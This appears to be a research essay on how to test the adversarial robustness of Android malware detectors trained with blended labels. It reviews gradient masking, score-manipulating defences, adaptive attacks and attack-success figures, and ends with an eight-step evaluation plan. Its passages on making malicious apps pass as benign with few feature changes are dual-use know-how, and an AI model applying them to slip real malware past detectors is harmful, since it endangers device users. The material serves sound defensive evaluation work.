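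If anything, DeepTrust tuned its defence to the attack. It chose its adversarial training settings with an optimiser that maximised the geometric mean of the detection rates on validation apps at 0, 25, 50 and 100 changes, with a penalty for false positives. It also chose λ for robustness. Tuning like this is reasonable, but it can favour settings that happen to defeat one search procedure.

The search uses no gradients, so gradient masking alone can't explain the gain of 5 percentage points at 25 changes. But a search guided by scores can fail for other reasons, and you can't tell a failed search from a robust detector by the detection rate alone.

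### Do softer scores help or hinder the attacker?

Blended labels could make the measured gain in robustness either too small or too large. As with defensive distillation, hard labels may push many scores so high that they round to exactly 1 and give the search no guidance. If blended labels keep more scores below 1, the measured gain would understate the real one. But if the scores were so soft that all altered versions of an app received nearly the same score, the search would again have little guidance, and part of the measured gain would be false.

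*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* tested extreme overconfidence and extreme underconfidence in a classifier of film reviews. Besides TextFooler, it used the attacks PWWS, which replaces words, and DeepWordBug, which changes single characters. Overconfidence raised accuracy from 20.4% to 59.3% under PWWS and from 20.1% to 65.6% under DeepWordBug. Underconfidence raised it only to 25.2% and 32.2%, respectively. When the attacker chose the best temperature for the logits before searching, all four of these raised accuracies fell to between 20.9% and 22.0%.

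Rounding could explain why even the underconfident model was harder to attack. Its average confidence was 50.00007%, and 32-bit numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.00000006 apart, so only about a dozen different scores fit between that average and the boundary. Blended labels at λ = 0.2, such as 0.86 for an unusual malicious app, are much further from 0.5.

Apart from the effects of rounding, the genetic search depends only on the order of the candidates' scores, so blended labels could misdirect it only by changing that order. This could happen, for example, if the score rises for a while as an app approaches the decision boundary.

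Reporting scores in a misleading order can protect an image classifier from attacks that rely on them. The defence in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) alters the scores a network reports without changing the network itself. Attackers try to lower the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. The defence divides margins into intervals of length 6 and reverses the order inside each, so it reports a true margin of 5 as 1 and a true margin of 1 as 5. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 1 therefore sees the reported margin rise and discards the change. The altered scores changed hardly any of the network's predicted classes, yet it kept 80.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2,500 queries by Square Attack, compared with 67.44% for the best adversarially trained network.

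In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) got around a later version, which mixes reversed and normal stretches. Their attack switched between looking for lower and higher margins whenever it stopped making progress. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, accuracy fell from 61.7% to 41.5%. Jumps in the score of DeepTrust's cascade can mislead a search in a similar way.

Nobody has checked whether blended labels mislead score-guided attacks on Android apps. Two tests would help to find out. The first gives the attack the raw logit in high precision, which removes the effect of rounding. The second uses an attack that sees only the verdict. Fu, Guo and Luo point out that altering scores gives no protection against such attacks, so if the blended network kept its lead against one, misleading scores could not be the reason. According to Chen, Huang and colleagues, though, verdict-only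 attacks need thousands of queries where score-guided attacks need dozens.

A test that removes the effect of confidence still shows real improvements. *Extreme Miscalibration* also describes training models at a temperature of 200. After the attacker had recalibrated both models, the model trained at 200 had 26.8% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 18.8% for the model trained at a temperature of 1.

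### What thirteen broken defences suggest

Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences, one of which trained a network to bring its output close to a target point for the input's class. This change to the training loss alone made them suspect that standard attacks would fail for the wrong reason. The defence's designers had tested it with attacks on the usual cross-entropy loss. When Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked the distance to the target points, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5%.

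Blended labels also change the loss, but there is less reason to suspect that an attack failed because of a poorly chosen loss when the detector has one logit. Any loss that depends on the app only through that logit has a gradient along the same line as the logit's, so attacking the logit directly covers all such losses. The logit may still change unevenly from one altered app to the next, and a better loss wouldn't fix that.

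DeepTrust as a whole is more like another of the thirteen defences, a group of networks trained to make different predictions. The group's designers had run attacks of only 10 small steps and reported 48% accuracy. Stronger tests required no new ideas. Tripling the step size lowered the accuracy to 26%, using 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times lowered it to 7%. A different attack then fooled the networks on all the remaining images.

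Combining a new defence with adversarial training can hide a weakness in the defence. One defence that averaged predictions over mixtures of images appeared to have 57% accuracy when its designers added adversarial training. Under a suitable attack it had 43.9%, against 42.5% for adversarial training alone. A test of DeepTrust's first network therefore needs to compare it with an otherwise identical network that has the same adversarial training but uses hard labels.

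Tramèr and colleagues state as an informal theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They recommend treating results against existing attacks as a sanity check and putting the main effort into attacking the defence's weakest parts. This advice is still relevant because adaptive attacks continue to break new defences, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples (2026)*, which adds that adversarial training holds up in practice but does not carry over to other kinds of attack.

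### When one kind of attack gives the wrong answer

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) produced extreme gradient masking with ordinary network parts. They put a small image-cleaning network, the front end, before an already trained classifier, then gave only the front end a very brief round of adversarial training. They also tested groups of three networks, with each query sent to one of the three at random. The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images. In the last column, the attack computes gradients as if the front end weren't there.

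| Model | No attack | PGD | Square Attack (no gradients) | PGD, bypassing the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91% | 0% | 1% | – |
| With front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Three ordinary networks, random choice | 92% | 2% | 76% | – |
| Three with front ends, random choice | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

PGD overestimates the robustness of the second model, Square Attack overestimates that of the third, and both overestimate that of the fourth. Only an attack designed around the front end exposes the fourth model's weakness. A group of three classifiers that also had mild adversarial training was 90.8% accurate under a version of AutoAttack extended for randomized models, but 18.2% accurate when the altered images came from an attack on the classifier without its front end.

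Boytsov and colleagues list three signs of masking: accuracy falls slowly as the permitted change grows and never reaches zero; attacks that don't use gradients beat attacks that do; and an attack that bypasses the suspect part succeeds. The second sign is informative because attacks that use gradients are normally stronger. Against an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18, PGD with true gradients left 42% accuracy, while a version that estimated gradients from scores left 53%. Running only the second version would have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by 11 points, and the Android test relied entirely on scores.

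### Eight Android detectors under a stronger attack

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) built σ-binary, an attack for yes-or-no features. It uses full knowledge of the detector, including its gradients, to search for the fewest feature changes that make a malicious app pass as benign. They tested it on an ordinary network and seven defences, none of which used blended labels. The data were 23,196 apps from the MalScan collection, dated 2011 to 2018, with 10,000 features of the same kind as in the ELSA benchmark.

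KDE, DLA, DNN+ and ICNN add a detector for altered apps. AT-rFGSM and AT-MaxMA use adversarial training, and PAD-SMA combines the two approaches. The table shows how often the attack succeeded within a given number of changes, the median number of changes it needed, and each detector's false positive rate without an attack.

| Detector | Within 10 changes | Within 50 changes | No limit | Median changes | False positives |
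|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 4 | 3.1% |
| KDE | 93.1% | 100% | 100% | 4 | 5.5% |
| DLA | 91.2% | 100% | 100% | 4 | 4.3% |
| DNN+ | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 4 | 6.2% |
| ICNN | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 4 | 10.6% |
| AT-rFGSM | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% | 10 | 6.5% |
| AT-MaxMA | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% | 30 | 9.6% |
| PAD-SMA | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% | 13 | 10.4% |

Only the defences with adversarial training made the attack noticeably harder. They also had two to three times as many false positives as the ordinary network, so some of their advantage may come from flagging apps more readily.

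PAD-SMA had looked far stronger in an earlier evaluation, where 15 gradient attacks with no limit on changes each succeeded less than 16.55% of the time, compared with 94.56% for σ-binary. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attribute the low rates to attacks that ran for too few steps, used the same settings against every defence, and converted their results crudely to yes-or-no features. Gradient attacks produce fractional values, such as 0.3 of a permission, which earlier studies had rounded at 0.5 or at random. The new conversion method makes the largest changes first and checks the detector's verdict after each one. This change alone raised the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack on PAD-SMA from 8.25% to 36.82%.

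Knowledge of the defence mattered even more. When σ-binary ignored PAD-SMA's detector for altered apps, it succeeded 3.32% of the time.

The study also included Mimicry, a gradient-free attack that makes malicious apps resemble benign ones. It succeeded 99.8% of the time against the ordinary network but only 67.2% of the time against PAD-SMA. A gradient-free attack can therefore succeed almost every time against an undefended detector and still make a defended one look more robust than it is. The genetic search on the ELSA benchmark could have had the same effect on the results for blended labels.

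### A test plan

A fuller test would add the following to the published comparison.

1. **A control with uniform smoothing at the same average softness.** Without it, nobody can tell whether the forest's predictions matter. Using the same λ would make the control much too soft. Suppose the forest's average score is 0.70 for malicious training apps and 0.03 for benign ones. At λ = 0.2, the blended labels are on average 0.06 and 0.006 away from the hard labels. Uniform smoothing moves a label by λ/2, so the matching values are 0.12 for malicious apps and 0.012 for benign ones. Shuffling the forest's scores among apps of the same class would make an even closer control, with exactly the same set of labels attached to the wrong apps.

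2. **Several training runs.** A single pair of runs can't rule out luck. If results vary between runs by 3.4 points, as they did under one of Herzog and colleagues' attacks, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 2.2 points. With ten runs it is 1.5. The choice of λ should use validation apps, so that the final test doesn't reward a lucky value.

3. **Equal false positive rates.** A network that flags more of everything looks more robust, so each network needs its own cut-off, and the attack should aim for a score below it.

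4. **Attacks with and without gradients.** Each kind can fail where the other succeeds. AutoAttack makes small changes to pixel values, so an attack built for yes-or-no features, such as σ-binary, should take its place. The genetic search needs more rounds and several random starts, continuing until extra effort stops lowering the detection rate. For DeepTrust, the search should see both networks' scores instead of the cascade's single score.

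5. **Transfer from the hard-label network and from the forest.** The tester should run altered apps that fool the hard-label network through the blended one. If they evade it more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack is failing, as it did on Fu, Chen and colleagues' smoothed image network. Apps that fool the forest answer a different question. If they evade the blended network more often than the hard-label one, the network has learned the forest's mistakes. The final detection rate should count an app as missed if any of the attacks got it through.

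6. **Budgets from one change upwards, until detection reaches zero.** The σ-binary attack got all the malware past five of its eight detectors within 20 changes, so a test that starts at 25 could miss most of the differences. At the other end, the blended network still caught 5.8% of malware after 100 changes, and nobody knows what happens beyond that. Detection might level off for a good reason, as it would for MalSets under attacks that only add code. The Android version of the unlimited attack on images should therefore be free to switch any feature on or off. It could then copy the feature list of a benign app that the detector accepts, so detection should fall to zero.

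7. **Modified real apps as well as feature lists.** Attacks on feature lists may exaggerate the danger, while the slower attacks on real apps may understate it. Testing the hard-label and blended networks on both would show whether a gain on lists survives in working software. The tester also has to confirm that the altered apps still behave as before.

8. **Later apps, year by year.** *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift (2026)* covers more than a decade of Android apps and reports that accuracy under attack fell as the gap between training and test years grew. Retraining on all the accumulated data reduced the loss but didn't remove it. The published ELSA results under attack combine all the test years. DeepTrust came second on the benchmark's separate track for newer apps, which involved no attack.

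The gain from softer labels might fade on unfamiliar data. In Yang and colleagues' tests, smoothing lowered TextFooler's success rate on restaurant reviews by 6 points when the model had trained on restaurant reviews, but by only 1 point when it had trained on film reviews. Two public datasets would make the yearly test possible on Android. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) and *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) both contain apps collected over many years to study how detectors age.
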